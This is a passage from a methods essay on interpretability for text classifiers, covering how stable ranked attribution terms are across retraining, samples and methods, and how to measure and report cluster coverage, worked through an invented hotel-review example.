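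Names based on the strongest examples can also be too narrow. The top examples for one feature were all about nuclear weapons, while weaker ones were about troops, threats and international conflict in general. Examples from the whole range of activation would give a better name.

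## Whether the ranked list is stable enough to cluster

The content of the clusters depends on which terms scored highly, whichever clustering method an analyst uses. Those terms can change if someone retrains the classifier, explains a different sample of documents or switches to another attribution method. A single stability figure can mix these different causes together.

### Retraining the classifier

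In fine-tuning, a random seed sets the starting weights of the final layers, the order of the training documents, and the units that dropout switches off. Two seeds can produce equally accurate classifiers with different top terms.

Rönnqvist and colleagues obtained their register keywords with SACX (Stable Attribution Class Explanation), a method that trains and explains the classifier 100 times. In each run, they shuffled 38,760 web pages, fine-tuned XLM-R on about two thirds of them and used integrated gradients to score the words in the rest. They took the 20 highest-scoring words from each correctly classified page and averaged each word's scores by class. They then discarded words with a selection frequency, the share of runs in which a word was taken for that class, below 0.7.

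Without that filter, the list for informational description, a register that includes research papers and reports, began with "lollies", "verdant", "especially", "endorsing" and "forebears". Nine of the top ten words came from a single run each, and the tenth, "colin", came from three. The first word to pass the filter was "abstract", in 45th place, with a selection frequency of 98%. To collect 100 stable keywords for a class, the team had to go down to rank 22,940 on average, and to 67,859 in the worst case.

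No word passed the filter for spoken texts, a small class that the classifiers identified poorly (average F1 26%). But poor classification can't explain "lollies", because F1 varied less between runs for informational description than for any other register.

The ranking rule explains part of this result. The team ranked words by mean score, which favours rare words, and pooling 100 runs collects the flukes from every run. A list from one run, ranked by total score, would probably look much more sensible. The filter also penalises rare words. Each run explains only a third of the pages, so a word found on a single page can appear in only about 33 of the 100 runs and can't reach 0.7, however consistently the classifiers treat it. But one run out of 100 is far below 33, so rarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

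The stable keywords had a mean selection frequency of 74%, compared with 92% for a linear classifier trained on the same splits. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the team chose the linear classifier's words differently, taking the 1,000 best per class in each run.

SACX changes the training pages, the starting weights and the explained pages at once. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, changed only the starting weights of the layers on top of the language model. They trained a pair of classifiers for each combination of four language models and four data sets, and the two classifiers in a pair made the same prediction for 88% to 98% of documents.

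When both classifiers made the same prediction for a document, the team compared the top quarter of tokens from each. They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For example, both classifiers rated a sentence about a "deftly wrought suspense yarn" as positive, but their six-token lists shared only "at" and "yarn", for a similarity of 2/10, or 20%. For another sentence, the lists were identical.

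The team also compared each trained classifier with an untrained version, in which they replaced the final layers with random ones. The table gives averages over the 16 combinations.

| Attribution method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
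| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

Two randomly chosen quarters of a document would have a similarity of about 14%, so the trained classifiers agree far more than they would by chance. Even 56% means that roughly seven in ten of the top tokens are the same. The second column is more worrying because, with the three gradient methods, a trained classifier's top tokens are about as similar to an untrained one's as to its trained twin's. The untrained version kept the underlying language model, and the team measured only the size of the gradient scores, not their sign. Much of what these methods highlight may therefore come from the language model rather than the task. With SHAP, a trained classifier's top tokens are clearly more similar to its trained twin's than to an untrained one's.

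The amount of change also depends on the task. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned 200 models on each of several data sets, changing only the seed. They scored words with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction back through the network and divides it among the tokens. When "John" marked one class and "James" the other, each model's scores correlated almost perfectly with the average of the others. When only the absence of "John" marked the second class, the correlation for that class fell to about 0.7. A hotel classifier may therefore give a steadier list for complaints than for reviews without complaints.

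On real texts, scores were steadier for separating astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than for separating French news reports from opinion pieces. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2024) found that, on a similar French task, a linear model built on linguistic features gave identical explanations every time but was slightly less accurate.

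The list can change after retraining because the old and new classifiers rely on different words, so a change isn't necessarily an error. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when some features are interchangeable, no ranking can simultaneously match every classifier, stay the same after retraining and put all features in order. If one run relies more on "eternal" than on "hell" and another does the reverse, a fixed ranking must be wrong about one run or leave the two words tied.

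They also trained 50 tree-based classifiers on newsgroup posts. The top word was unstable in 60% of posts, even though the rankings had an average correlation of 0.905. The ranking can therefore be fairly steady overall even when results for single documents are unstable.

Averaging over training runs gives a stable list, but the list describes the training procedure rather than any one classifier. That suits Rönnqvist and colleagues, who wanted to characterise registers. An auditor of a classifier already in use needs that classifier's own list, and can retrain to see whether the findings are likely to hold for the next version.

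### Explaining a different sample of documents

Even for a fixed classifier, the ranking depends on which documents the analyst explains. The analyst can check this with a bootstrap, which takes little compute. The analyst draws documents at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original corpus, adds up their stored scores, and repeats this a few hundred times.

For a rough estimate, suppose a term occurs $n$ times, each time in a different review and with the same score $s$. Its total then varies between samples with a standard deviation of about $s\sqrt{n}$. In the hotel example, this gives 20 ± 3.2 for "dirty", 4 ± 0.4 for "not" and 2 ± 0.7 for "monday". The terms below the cutoff have totals of at most 2, and several may be close to that, so "monday" will often drop out of the top eight. "Not" will stay in nearly every sample's top eight.

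The least certain terms are usually those near the cutoff. An analyst can reduce this uncertainty by placing the cutoff at a gap in the totals, which doesn't require looking at the terms.

### Switching the attribution method

The scores can change even when the classifier and the documents stay the same. *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (2026) tests this on a model that classifies clinical studies by whether they used rigorous methods. The classifier is based on BioLinkBERT, a version of BERT for biomedical text. The team scored all 80,901 tokens in the records of 200 studies with SHAP and integrated gradients. They also had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, mask tokens, observe the classifier's output and assign scores. One kind of prompt gave GPT-4o the tokens, and the other gave it only their positions.

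The scores from SHAP and integrated gradients had a Pearson correlation of 0.367. Their rank correlations were lower, at 0.275 (Spearman) and 0.192 (Kendall). GPT-4o's scores had a Pearson correlation of at most 0.032 with those from either method, and the scores from its two prompts correlated at only 0.083 with each other.

The team then masked tokens in order of importance and measured the average change in the predicted probability. A larger change suggests a better ranking. SHAP scored 0.222 and integrated gradients 0.225, while GPT-4o scored 0.025 and 0.029. This is a good reason not to use GPT-4o to produce the scores in this way. The results also show that two methods can do equally well on a masking test and still disagree about most tokens.

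A top-k list may be less affected than these correlations suggest, because the correlations include thousands of tokens that hardly matter. Among tokens that occurred at least ten times, both SHAP and integrated gradients gave prominence to words about study design, such as "cohort", "pilot", "randomly" and "blind". An analyst would probably form a study design cluster from either list, though the cluster's share of the score could differ between the two.

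Attribution methods often agree only weakly. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks that found median rank correlations below 0.5. They argue that disagreement is informative only if the methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and simulate missing words in the same way. In the BioLinkBERT study, integrated gradients measured the change from a blank text, to which the classifier gave an 11.7% probability of rigour, whereas SHAP removed groups of tokens from the document. An analyst should match these settings as closely as the methods allow before treating disagreement as a fault.

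### Testing methods with planted shortcuts

Two methods could agree and both be wrong. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) built a test with a known answer. They invented tokens that didn't occur in the data, inserted them into copies of real texts, and set each copy's label according to the inserted tokens. Adding these copies enlarged each data set by 20%. They then trained one classifier on the enlarged data and another on the original.

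Two checks confirmed that the first classifier used the shortcut. On new texts containing the planted tokens, the first classifier reached almost 100% accuracy, while the classifier trained on the original data got 50%, no better than guessing. A good attribution method should therefore put the planted tokens at the top of its ranked list.

The team planted three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, one token determined the label. In the second, a token determined the label only if another token was also present. In the third, the label depended on the order of two tokens. The table gives the share of top places that went to planted tokens, counting only the top place for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the others. The classifier was BERT, and the ranges cover three data sets.

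| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |

The zero baseline, which Aghababaei and colleagues preferred, did no better here than gradient times embedding. Replacing it with the embedding of BERT's mask token, which stands for a hidden word, helped in nearly every case. The results don't carry over to other kinds of model. On an LSTM, an older type of network, gradient length found only about half of the planted tokens in most cases.

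Gradient length, the most accurate method on BERT, can help find terms, but it lacks completeness. Its scores don't add up to the model's output, so they can't give a meaningful percentage of the evidence. An analyst who wants a percentage could plant shortcuts in their own data and choose the additive method that finds them best. SHAP is an obvious candidate, although Bastings and colleagues didn't test it.

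A planted token is easier to find than most real evidence because it determines the label by itself. A method that misses it is hard to trust, but finding it doesn't show that the method works on a classifier that combines many weak clues. Each result also comes from a single training run.

### Whether clusters are steadier than single terms

Defenders of cluster summaries can accept that individual terms move up and down the list. If retraining shifts weight from "dirty" to "stained", the cleanliness cluster may keep the same share of the score. Several words in a review can support the same class, and Zafar and colleagues suggest this redundancy as one cause of the instability they found.

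Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, work out the theory for the lasso, a linear method that gives most features a weight of zero. If ten features are near-copies of one hidden signal, the lasso tends to pick one of them at random. Over many random halves of the data, it selects each one about 10% of the time, even though it picks up the signal nearly every time. A threshold of 70% would reject all ten. Faletto and Bien instead count how often the lasso selects at least one feature from the cluster of near-copies.

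Applying this to a top-k list would keep groups of synonyms that a filter like the one in SACX discards. However, it also favours large clusters. A cluster of ten unrelated words appears in 65% of runs even if each word appears, independently, in only 10%. The cluster's share of the score is a better measure because adding a word that rarely matters hardly changes it.

The theory may also fit synonyms poorly. A classifier needs only one of two near-copies because they occur together, but it needs both "dirty" and "stained" because they often occur in different reviews. A language model also represents these synonyms similarly, and a run that gives more weight to one may give more to the other. In that case, adding their scores would not make the total steadier.

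The table shows both possibilities for the hotel classifier. The figures are invented points of positive attribution, out of 140 in each run.

| Term or cluster | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dirty | 20 | 12 | 17 | 9 |
| smell | 8 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| stained | 6 | 12 | 10 | 15 |
| **Cleanliness** | 34 | 33 | 35 | 34 |
| rude | 15 | 9 | 18 | 11 |
| ignored | 5 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
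| **Service** | 20 | 12 | 25 | 15 |

The cleanliness words swap ranks with each other, and their cluster's share of the score stays between 24% and 25%. The service cluster's share varies more, from 9% to 18%, with its words moving up and down the list together.

The closest evidence from text classifiers is a comparison of sentences and tokens in *More Than Words* (2021). Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues repeated the test with different starting weights, and the top sentences agreed better than the top tokens in 8 of 12 combinations of model and data set. With BERT on film reviews, the two classifiers had exactly the same top quarter of sentences in 53% of cases and never had the same top quarter of tokens.

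Exact matches are easier when a document has only a few units to rank, but that can't explain the whole gain, because rankings from trained and untrained classifiers usually agreed less for sentences than for tokens. On Wikipedia articles, however, where the task was to detect promotional writing, sentence rankings were 4 to 25 points less stable than token rankings after retraining.

The stability of a larger unit's score also depends on how it is calculated. Because SHAP relies on sampling, its scores can change even for the same classifier and document. *More Than Words* reports that repeated runs agreed better when SHAP removed whole sentences, but often agreed less well when token scores were added up instead. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result across nine seeds. Combining fine-grained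 scores into scores for spoken words didn't improve agreement, but removing whole words did when the task depended on particular words. These results are discouraging for clusters, whose scores are usually sums of term scores, but they give some support to deleting a whole cluster at once, as T-EBAnO does.

*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) offers a more distant comparison. It traces the behaviour of models for tabular data back to their artificial training tasks. Combining the scores of tasks from the same generating mechanism raised stability modestly but consistently, from 0.85 to 0.91 for one method and from 0.78 to 0.84 for another. These groups resemble concept clusters more than sentences do, because their members share an origin rather than a position.

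### Testing the clusters directly

None of these experiments grouped words by meaning, so an analyst has to test the clusters in question. The test repeats the pipeline with several seeds, keeping the training data, attribution method and explained documents fixed. The analyst pools the terms that reach the top-k list in any run, forms clusters from the pooled list once, and calculates each cluster's share of the corpus's positive attribution in every run. Comparing the variance of the cluster with that of its members shows whether the grouping helped:

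$$V = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\left(\sum_{t \in g} a_t\right)}{\sum_{t \in g} \operatorname{Var}(a_t)}$$

Here $g$ is the cluster and $a_t$ is term $t$'s share of the score in a given run. $V$ is about 1 if the terms' shares vary independently, lower if some rise as others fall, and higher if they rise and fall together. In the table, $V$ is 0.02 for cleanliness and 1.7 for service.

A low $V$ isn't enough by itself, because the shares must add up to 100%. When one term's share rises, others must fall, so even arbitrary groups will show some offsetting changes. The analyst should calculate $V$ for many random groups with the same number of terms and similar scores. If the cleanliness cluster is no steadier than those groups, its shared meaning isn't what makes it stable.

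Keeping the clusters fixed tests whether their weight is stable across runs, but not whether the same terms would be grouped together again. For computed clusters, the analyst can also run the algorithm separately on each run's list and count how often each pair of terms ends up together. Human annotators would remember their earlier decisions, so a fairer check is to give the lists from different runs to different annotators, with the same codebook. Units inside the classifier aren't numbered consistently across runs, so unit 3 in one run may correspond to unit 8 in another. The analyst has to match units by the occurrences they respond to before comparing their shares.

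The number of runs limits what the test can detect. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), which looks for words that make exam questions work differently for different groups of people, retrained each model with one more seed. Two runs can reveal a serious problem but can't measure its size. For a term with a true selection frequency of 0.7, the standard error of the estimated frequency is about 0.14 with ten runs and 0.05 with 100. Ten runs are too few to apply a threshold of 0.7 with confidence, though they may be enough to show that a cluster's share ranges from 9% to 18%.

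The analyst can then keep the seed fixed and repeat the test, first on bootstrap samples of the documents and then with a different attribution method. If the service cluster varies only between seeds, a summary of the classifier in use can still report the cluster's share, with a warning that it may change after retraining. If the cluster varies between samples, the analyst needs more documents. If it varies between attribution methods with matched settings, the summary should give the share under each method.

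## How much of the ranked terms, the total score and the documents the clusters cover

A coverage figure is the total the clusters account for, divided by the total they could have accounted for. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the denominator. Suppose the hotel manager puts "dirty", "smell" and "stained" in a cluster called "cleanliness", puts "rude" and "ignored" in one called "staff", and leaves out "refund", "not" and "monday". These two clusters correctly can be said to cover 62.5%, 77% or 39% of the evidence for complaints, depending on the denominator.

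### Four measures of coverage

Let $L$ be the top-k list, $G$ the listed terms that belong to at least one cluster, $V$ all the terms in the corpus, and $D$ a set of documents. Let $a_t$ be the aggregate score of term $t$, counting only contributions towards the class. Then

$$\text{count coverage} = \frac{|G|}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{weighted coverage} = \frac{\sum_{t \in G} a_t}{\sum_{t \in L} a_t}$$

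$$\text{total coverage} = \frac{\sum_{t \in G} a_t}{\sum_{t \in V} a_t} \qquad\qquad \text{document coverage} = \frac{|\{d \in D : d \text{ contains a term in } G\}|}{|D|}$$

The scores alone are not enough to calculate document coverage. Suppose the hotel corpus has 500 reviews and the classifier flagged 150 of them as complaints. At the rates used earlier to group terms by class, the five clustered terms occur 93 times in flagged reviews. Some reviews contain more than one of these terms, so suppose the 93 occurrences fall in 75 different reviews.

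| Measure | Question it answers | Hotel clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Count coverage | How many of the listed terms fit a cluster? | 5 of 8, or 62.5% |
| Weighted coverage | How much of the list's score falls on clustered terms? | 54 of 70, or 77% |
| Total coverage | How much of all the evidence for the class falls on clustered terms? | 54 of 140, or 39% |
| Document coverage | How many of the flagged reviews contain a clustered term? | 75 of 150, or 50% |

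Weighted coverage is higher than count coverage here because the clustered terms average 10.8 points each, while the list as a whole averages 8.75. Total coverage is lower because the list holds only half of the positive attribution in the corpus:

$$\text{total coverage} = \text{weighted coverage} \times \frac{\sum_{t \in L} a_t}{\sum_{t \in V} a_t} \approx 0.77 \times 0.50 \approx 0.39$$

A summary that reports the 77% must also name the denominator, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the clusters hold three quarters of the evidence or a small fraction of it. The gap can be much wider in real data. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, studied a Llama model fine-tuned on bad medical advice and scored each of the 409,330 tokens in the training answers by how much the fine-tuning had raised its log-probability. The model generates text instead of classifying it, but the shares are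 calculated the same way. Words that overstate the certainty of advice, such as "completely" and "safe", held 12.9% of the score in the highest-ranked 1% of tokens. That top 1% held only 9.6% of the total positive score, so the occurrences of these words within it held about 1.2% of the total.

Document coverage also depends on whether it is measured over all reviews or only the flagged ones. The five hotel terms occur 17 times in the 350 reviews that the classifier didn't flag. If each occurrence is in a different review, the clusters cover 92 of all 500 reviews, or 18%, compared with 50% of the flagged ones. An auditor who wants to know why the classifier flagged reviews needs the 50% figure.

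A term's presence in a review doesn't show that it influenced the prediction. A flagged review that praises the smell of fresh bread and complains about the bill still counts as covered. A stricter measure would count a review as covered only if clustered terms supply at least half of its positive attribution.

None of the four measures captures behavioural coverage, which is whether the classifier would make the same predictions from the clustered terms alone. But document coverage does limit how many predictions can change when the clustered terms are deleted. When Mor and colleagues deleted top terms to test their rankings, documents that contained none of those terms stayed unchanged. If document coverage is 50%, deleting every clustered term leaves half of the flagged reviews unchanged.

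### Raising the figure without learning anything

If the manager renames "staff" as "service" and adds "refund" to it, count coverage rises to 75% (6 of 8), weighted coverage to 91% (64 of 70) and total coverage to 46% (64 of 140). The classifier and its scores have not changed, but the new label is vaguer.

The wider cluster may still be right, and reading the 25 occurrences would show whether it is. If most of the reviews that mention a refund describe staff refusing one, "service" is a fair description. If most of these guests wanted their money back because the room was dirty, the wider cluster raises the figure but misdescribes the evidence.

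A label such as "words found in complaints" would cover the whole list, with count and weighted coverage of 100% and total coverage of 50%. Merging "cleanliness" and "staff" into "bad experience" leaves all four figures unchanged. Unlike the clustering method of Baker and McCallum, coverage doesn't penalise a merger for the information it loses.

An analyst can also reach 100% by giving every leftover term its own cluster, with "refund" under "money", "not" under "negation" and "monday" under "days of the week". *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) describes a similar problem with a lexicon for analysing judges' reasons for preferring one model's answer to another's. The team grouped keywords into dimensions, such as clear structure, and revised the groups several times. They discarded any dimension supported by only one keyword, calling this an "everything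 matches" failure, and settled the final version after reading 36 cases. A comparable rule for a top-k list is to require at least two terms per cluster.

The best protection is to write the cluster definitions before calculating any coverage. If it is unclear whether a term belongs in a cluster, the analyst can report coverage with and without it. For the hotel clusters, total coverage is 39% without "refund" and 46% with it, and that range is more informative than either figure alone.

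### Negative scores

The hotel figures count only contributions towards the complaint class. Words such as "lovely" count against that class, as does "smell" in reviews that praise the bread. Suppose the corpus contains 60 points of negative attribution, 3 of which fall on "smell" and none on the other clustered terms. The analyst can ignore the negative points, subtract them, or add up the absolute values of all the scores.

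| Counting rule | Clustered terms | Whole corpus | Total coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scores only | 54 | 140 | 39% |
| Net scores | 51 | 80 | 64% |
| Absolute scores | 57 | 200 | 29% |

Counting only positive scores is usually clearer than using the net total, as long as you state this in the summary and report the evidence against the class separately. With an additive attribution method, the net total equals the change in the classifier's output, but the clusters' share of it can exceed 100%. If the corpus had 100 points of negative attribution, still with 3 of them on "smell", the net total would be 40 and the clusters would cover 128% of it.

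An analyst who uses absolute scores must also choose whether to take absolute values before or after adding terms together. *Explainable text-tabular models for predicting mortality risk in companion animals* adds up the SHAP values of all the tokens in a text field of an animal's record and then takes the absolute value. If one term in a cluster scores +0.5 in a review and another scores −0.4, this order gives 0.1, the size of the cluster's net effect on that prediction, whereas taking absolute values first gives 0.9, the total amount its terms pushed the prediction in either direction.

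Madsen and colleagues use absolute values in "concept contribution", a measure that resembles total coverage. Their language model, Steerling-8B, computes each output score as the sum of a part $s_n$ from the named concepts in Atlas, a part $s_u$ from unnamed concepts that the model found in training, and a remainder $r$. The measure is

$$\frac{|s_n| + |s_u|}{|s_n| + |s_u| + |r|}$$

averaged over predictions. Steerling-8B scored 0.876. The unnamed concepts count as covered, so readers can't take this to mean that people understand 87.6% of the model's evidence. Absolute values can also make the remainder look minor. If the three parts are +5, −4 and +1, the measure is 0.9, although the output is only 2 and the remainder supplies half of it.

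The result also depends on the method of averaging over predictions. Suppose clustered terms supply 0.8 of the 1.0 points of positive attribution in one review and none of the 0.2 points in another. The average of the two shares, which describes a typical review, is 40%. Pooling the points to describe the evidence across the corpus gives 0.8 of 1.2, or 67%.

### Terms in more than one cluster

If the manager adds a "restaurant" cluster and puts "smell" in it as well as in "cleanliness", the cluster totals are 34, 20 and 8. They add up to 62, or 89% of the list's score, even though the clusters still contain the same five terms. With enough overlap, the sum can exceed 100%. The formulas above avoid this by counting each clustered term once, so weighted coverage stays at 77%.

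Scoring each cluster separately requires a rule for dividing the points of a shared term. An equal split gives 4 points of "smell" to each cluster. *Conceptizer* (2026), which groups a language model's vocabulary into concepts, likewise splits a word's share equally among the concepts it belongs to. An equal split is sensitive to accidental memberships. In the paper's data, "care" belongs to 45 concepts, 12 of them only because longer words such as "careworn" and "carefree" begin with the same token. Without those 12, each remaining concept would get 1/33 of the word's share instead of 1/45, which is over a third more.

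Another rule is to rank the clusters and assign each shared term to the highest-ranked cluster that contains it. Masud and Parvez do this with their word lists, counting a word as certainty if it fits both the certainty list and the list of function words. The certainty list includes "not", "all", "any" and "should". The total stays correct, but the rule favours the group that the paper is about. They acknowledge that the certainty list is coarse and overlaps with common function words.

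The most accurate solution is to divide the term by occurrence, which clustering words in context makes possible.

### Long tails and the choice of *k*

Low total coverage can mean that the clusters are poor or that the evidence is thinly spread. In the data of Masud and Parvez, the top 5% of tokens held 32.4% of the positive score and the top 10% held 50.5%. They describe this as heavily concentrated, yet nearly half of the score lay outside the top 10%. These figures are for individual occurrences of tokens, and the concentration by distinct word may differ.

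Jalali and colleagues describe the same problem in classifiers. When a model uses tens of thousands of words, each top word contributes little to its overall performance, and only a small percentage of messages contain the top words. They suggest that an analyst may need to review at least the top 100 words to cover the documents well. At $k = 8$, a real hotel classifier would probably have much lower total coverage than the invented one.

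Instead of fixing $k$, the analyst can fix the share of the score that the list must hold. Garg and colleagues do this within a document when they run LACOAT, setting the share at half. Applied to a whole corpus, this rule produces longer lists for classes whose evidence is spread over more terms. With the share at half, total coverage is about half of weighted coverage for every class, which makes the classes easier to compare. The summary should still report how many terms are in each list, because sorting 2,000 terms is a very different task from sorting eight.

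### Two published measures with the same name

"Coverage" has other meanings in research on classifiers. Rönnqvist and colleagues use it for the average share of a class's keywords that occur in one of its documents. If $C$ is the set of classes, $K_c$ the keywords for class $c$ and $T_c$ its documents, their measure is

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{t \in T_c}\frac{|K_c \cap t|}{|K_c|}$$

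This formula doesn't use clusters or scores. A figure of 10% means that a typical document contains 10 of its class's 100 keywords. Document coverage could still be 100%, because every document could contain at least one of them.

They pair the measure with two kinds of distinctiveness. Intrinsic distinctiveness is the share of a class's keywords that appear on no other class's list, averaged over the classes. For extrinsic distinctiveness, they first calculate cross-coverage (XCov), which applies the coverage formula to documents outside the class, and then take

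$$\text{Dist}_{\text{ext}} = \frac{\text{Cov} - \text{XCov}}{\text{Cov}}$$

This is 0 if the keywords are equally common inside and outside the class, and 1 if they never occur outside it. The table compares the keywords from their language model with those from a linear classifier and from TF-IDF. The cross-coverage column can be calculated from the other figures.

| Method | Coverage | Cross-coverage | Extrinsic distinctiveness | Intrinsic distinctiveness |
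|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (SACX) | 10.1% | 5.6% | 44.3% | 82.6% |
| Linear classifier | 10.5% | 6.3% | 39.9% | 91.4% |
| TF-IDF | 10.4% | 5.8% | 43.9% | 29.9% |

The three methods have similar coverage, although their lists are very different. About 70% of the TF-IDF keywords also appear on another class's list, compared with 9% for the linear classifier. Judged by coverage alone, the lists would seem equally good.

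Improving one measure can also worsen another. By changing the settings of SACX, the team could raise coverage to 11.3%, extrinsic distinctiveness to 59.0% or intrinsic distinctiveness to 85.4%, but maximising either kind of distinctiveness severely reduced coverage. For the table, the team used compromise settings that they found by searching against these same measures, so the scores for SACX may be slightly too high.

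The conflict arises because a list can gain coverage by including common words that hardly distinguish the class. In the hotel list, if no review uses the same term twice, the eight terms occur 178 times in the 150 flagged reviews and 65 times in the other 350. Coverage in this sense is 178/(8 × 150), or 14.8%, cross-coverage is 2.3%, and extrinsic distinctiveness is 84%. Removing "not", which is common everywhere, raises distinctiveness to 91% but lowers coverage to 11.2%.

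The other measure is the one by which SP-LIME picks representative documents. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the coverage of a set $S$ of chosen documents as

$$c(S) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\bigl[\exists\, i \in S : W_{ij} > 0\bigr]\, I_j, \qquad I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the absolute LIME score of word $j$ in document $i$. The bracket is 1 if the word appears in the explanation of at least one chosen document, and 0 otherwise. The measure is therefore the total importance of the words that a reader of those explanations would see, with each word counted once.

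Finding the best set is computationally hard, so SP-LIME builds one greedily, at each step adding the document that raises coverage the most. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage. Suppose the explanation of one hotel review lists "dirty" and "smell", a second lists "dirty" and "stained", and a third lists "rude" and "refund". If each term's importance is the square root of its total in the hotel table, the reviews cover 7.3, 6.9 and 7.0 points. SP-LIME picks the first review and then the third, which adds 7.0 points, whereas the second would add only 2.4 for "stained" because "dirty" is already covered.

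Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on two classifiers of newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. The first was more accurate on the posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about religion (57.3% against 69.0%), because it relied on headers and people's names. Crowd workers saw explanations of a few posts and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. They chose correctly more often when SP-LIME had picked the posts than when they were chosen at random. This supports using the measure to choose documents, but the experiment didn't involve clusters.

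If clusters replace documents in the formula, $c$ becomes the numerator of weighted coverage, except for the square root. The square root lowers the hotel clusters' share of the list's score from 77% to 71%.

### Comparing with chance

People can find a theme in almost any list of words, so a count coverage of 62.5% means little until the analyst knows how many irrelevant terms the same people would have clustered. To find out, the analyst can mix the top-k terms with decoys that occur about equally often but have scores near zero. The annotators shouldn't know which terms are which. Suppose the hotel decoys are "towel", "floor", "desk", "lobby", "taxi", "june", "booked" and "and". If the annotators put "towel" and "floor" under cleanliness and "desk" under staff, they have clustered 3 of 8 decoys, or 37.5%. Correcting for this in the same way as Cohen's kappa gives

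$$\frac{0.625 - 0.375}{1 - 0.375} = 0.4$$

which is much less impressive than 62.5%.

Weighted coverage needs a different baseline, which is the coverage of terms picked at random. Five random terms from the eight listed would have an expected weighted coverage of 62.5%, the same as the count coverage. The manager's clusters reach 77%, but 8 of the 56 possible sets of five terms, or one in seven, do at least as well. The high weighted coverage is therefore no evidence that the clusters found the terms that matter most. The same comparison would be far more informative on a list of a hundred terms.

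To assess total coverage, the analyst can compare the clusters with random groups drawn from the whole vocabulary, with the same number of terms and occurrences. The hotel clusters would almost certainly have higher coverage than these groups, but so would nearly any group of terms from the top of the list. The comparison therefore tests the ranking and gives little information about the clusters.

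Matching the frequency of the terms is important because frequency affects aggregate scores. Masud and Parvez found a strong effect of a related kind. In both Llama and a second model, Qwen, their certainty words had about two and a half times as large a share of the top score as of the corpus. But tokens that the original model found hard to predict also tended to score highly. They therefore sorted the tokens into five bands by predictability, and calculated for each word group $c$ and band $q$

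$$E(c, q) = \frac{P(c \mid \text{top } 1\%,\, q)}{P(c \mid q)}$$

which is above 1 if the group is more common among top-scoring tokens than among all tokens in the band. The median for certainty words was 1.86 in Llama but only 1.10 in Qwen. In Qwen, then, these words ranked highly mostly because they were hard to predict, and a comparison with unmatched words would have missed that.

### Comparing with clusters made for another class

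An analyst can also apply a codebook written for a different class. Suppose another team has sorted the hotel's praise words under cleanliness, staff, location and value for money. Annotators applying those definitions to the complaint list would cluster the same five terms and could also put "refund" under value for money. That would bring count coverage to 75%, higher than for the clusters made for complaints.

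Coverage may be high here only because most words in hotel reviews concern some aspect of a hotel. The manager may not mind, since a manager can act on those aspects. An auditor who wants to know what distinguishes complaints from praise needs narrower definitions, such as "dirt or damage in the room", and should check that they cover little of the praise list.

The comparison needs definitions as well as the clustered terms, because a two-class classifier's lists usually share few words. Document coverage needs only the terms. The clusters reach 50% of the flagged reviews and 5% of the others, and this contrast works like the cross-coverage of Rönnqvist and colleagues. If the manager added "not" as a cluster called "negation", document coverage would rise sharply in both groups, but total coverage would rise by only 3 points.

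### Plotting coverage against *k*

Coverage at a single value of $k$ can look high by chance or because someone picked that value to make it so, so the analyst should calculate it for several values. The table uses the manager's definitions throughout. For $k = 20$, it assumes that the next twelve terms score 1.5 points each and that four of them fit a cluster.

| *k* | Count coverage | Weighted coverage | Total coverage |
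|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| 4 | 75% | 81% | 31% |
| 6 | 83% | 84% | 39% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 77% | 39% |
| 20 | 45% | 68% | 43% |

Count and weighted coverage are highest for the two-term list, which is the least useful summary. Total coverage can't fall as the list grows, because its denominator stays the same and the clusters can only gain terms. It is therefore the safest of the three measures for comparing lists of different lengths.

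Total coverage is flat between six and eight terms because "not" and "monday" fit no cluster. In the table it rises again by $k = 20$, which suggests that weaker terms repeat the same themes. If it had stayed flat up to $k = 100$, the clusters would describe only the top of the list.

### Reporting coverage and the remainder

A short report of the hotel result could read as follows:

Eight terms account for half of the positive attribution towards "complaint" in 500 reviews. Two clusters, cleanliness and staff, contain five of these terms (62.5%), which account for 77% of the eight terms' total score and 39% of all positive attribution. At least one clustered term appears in 50% of flagged reviews and 5% of the others. The annotators who made these clusters also clustered 37.5% of decoy terms. If "refund" were counted under staff, the clusters would cover 75% of the eight terms, 91% of their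 total score and 46% of all positive attribution.

The report should also state the attribution method and its baseline, the rule for combining scores, and the rule for terms in more than one cluster. A table can then account for all the positive attribution, including the part outside the clusters.

| Terms | Points | Share of positive attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanliness: dirty, smell, stained | 34 | 24.3% |
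| Staff: rude, ignored | 20 | 14.3% |
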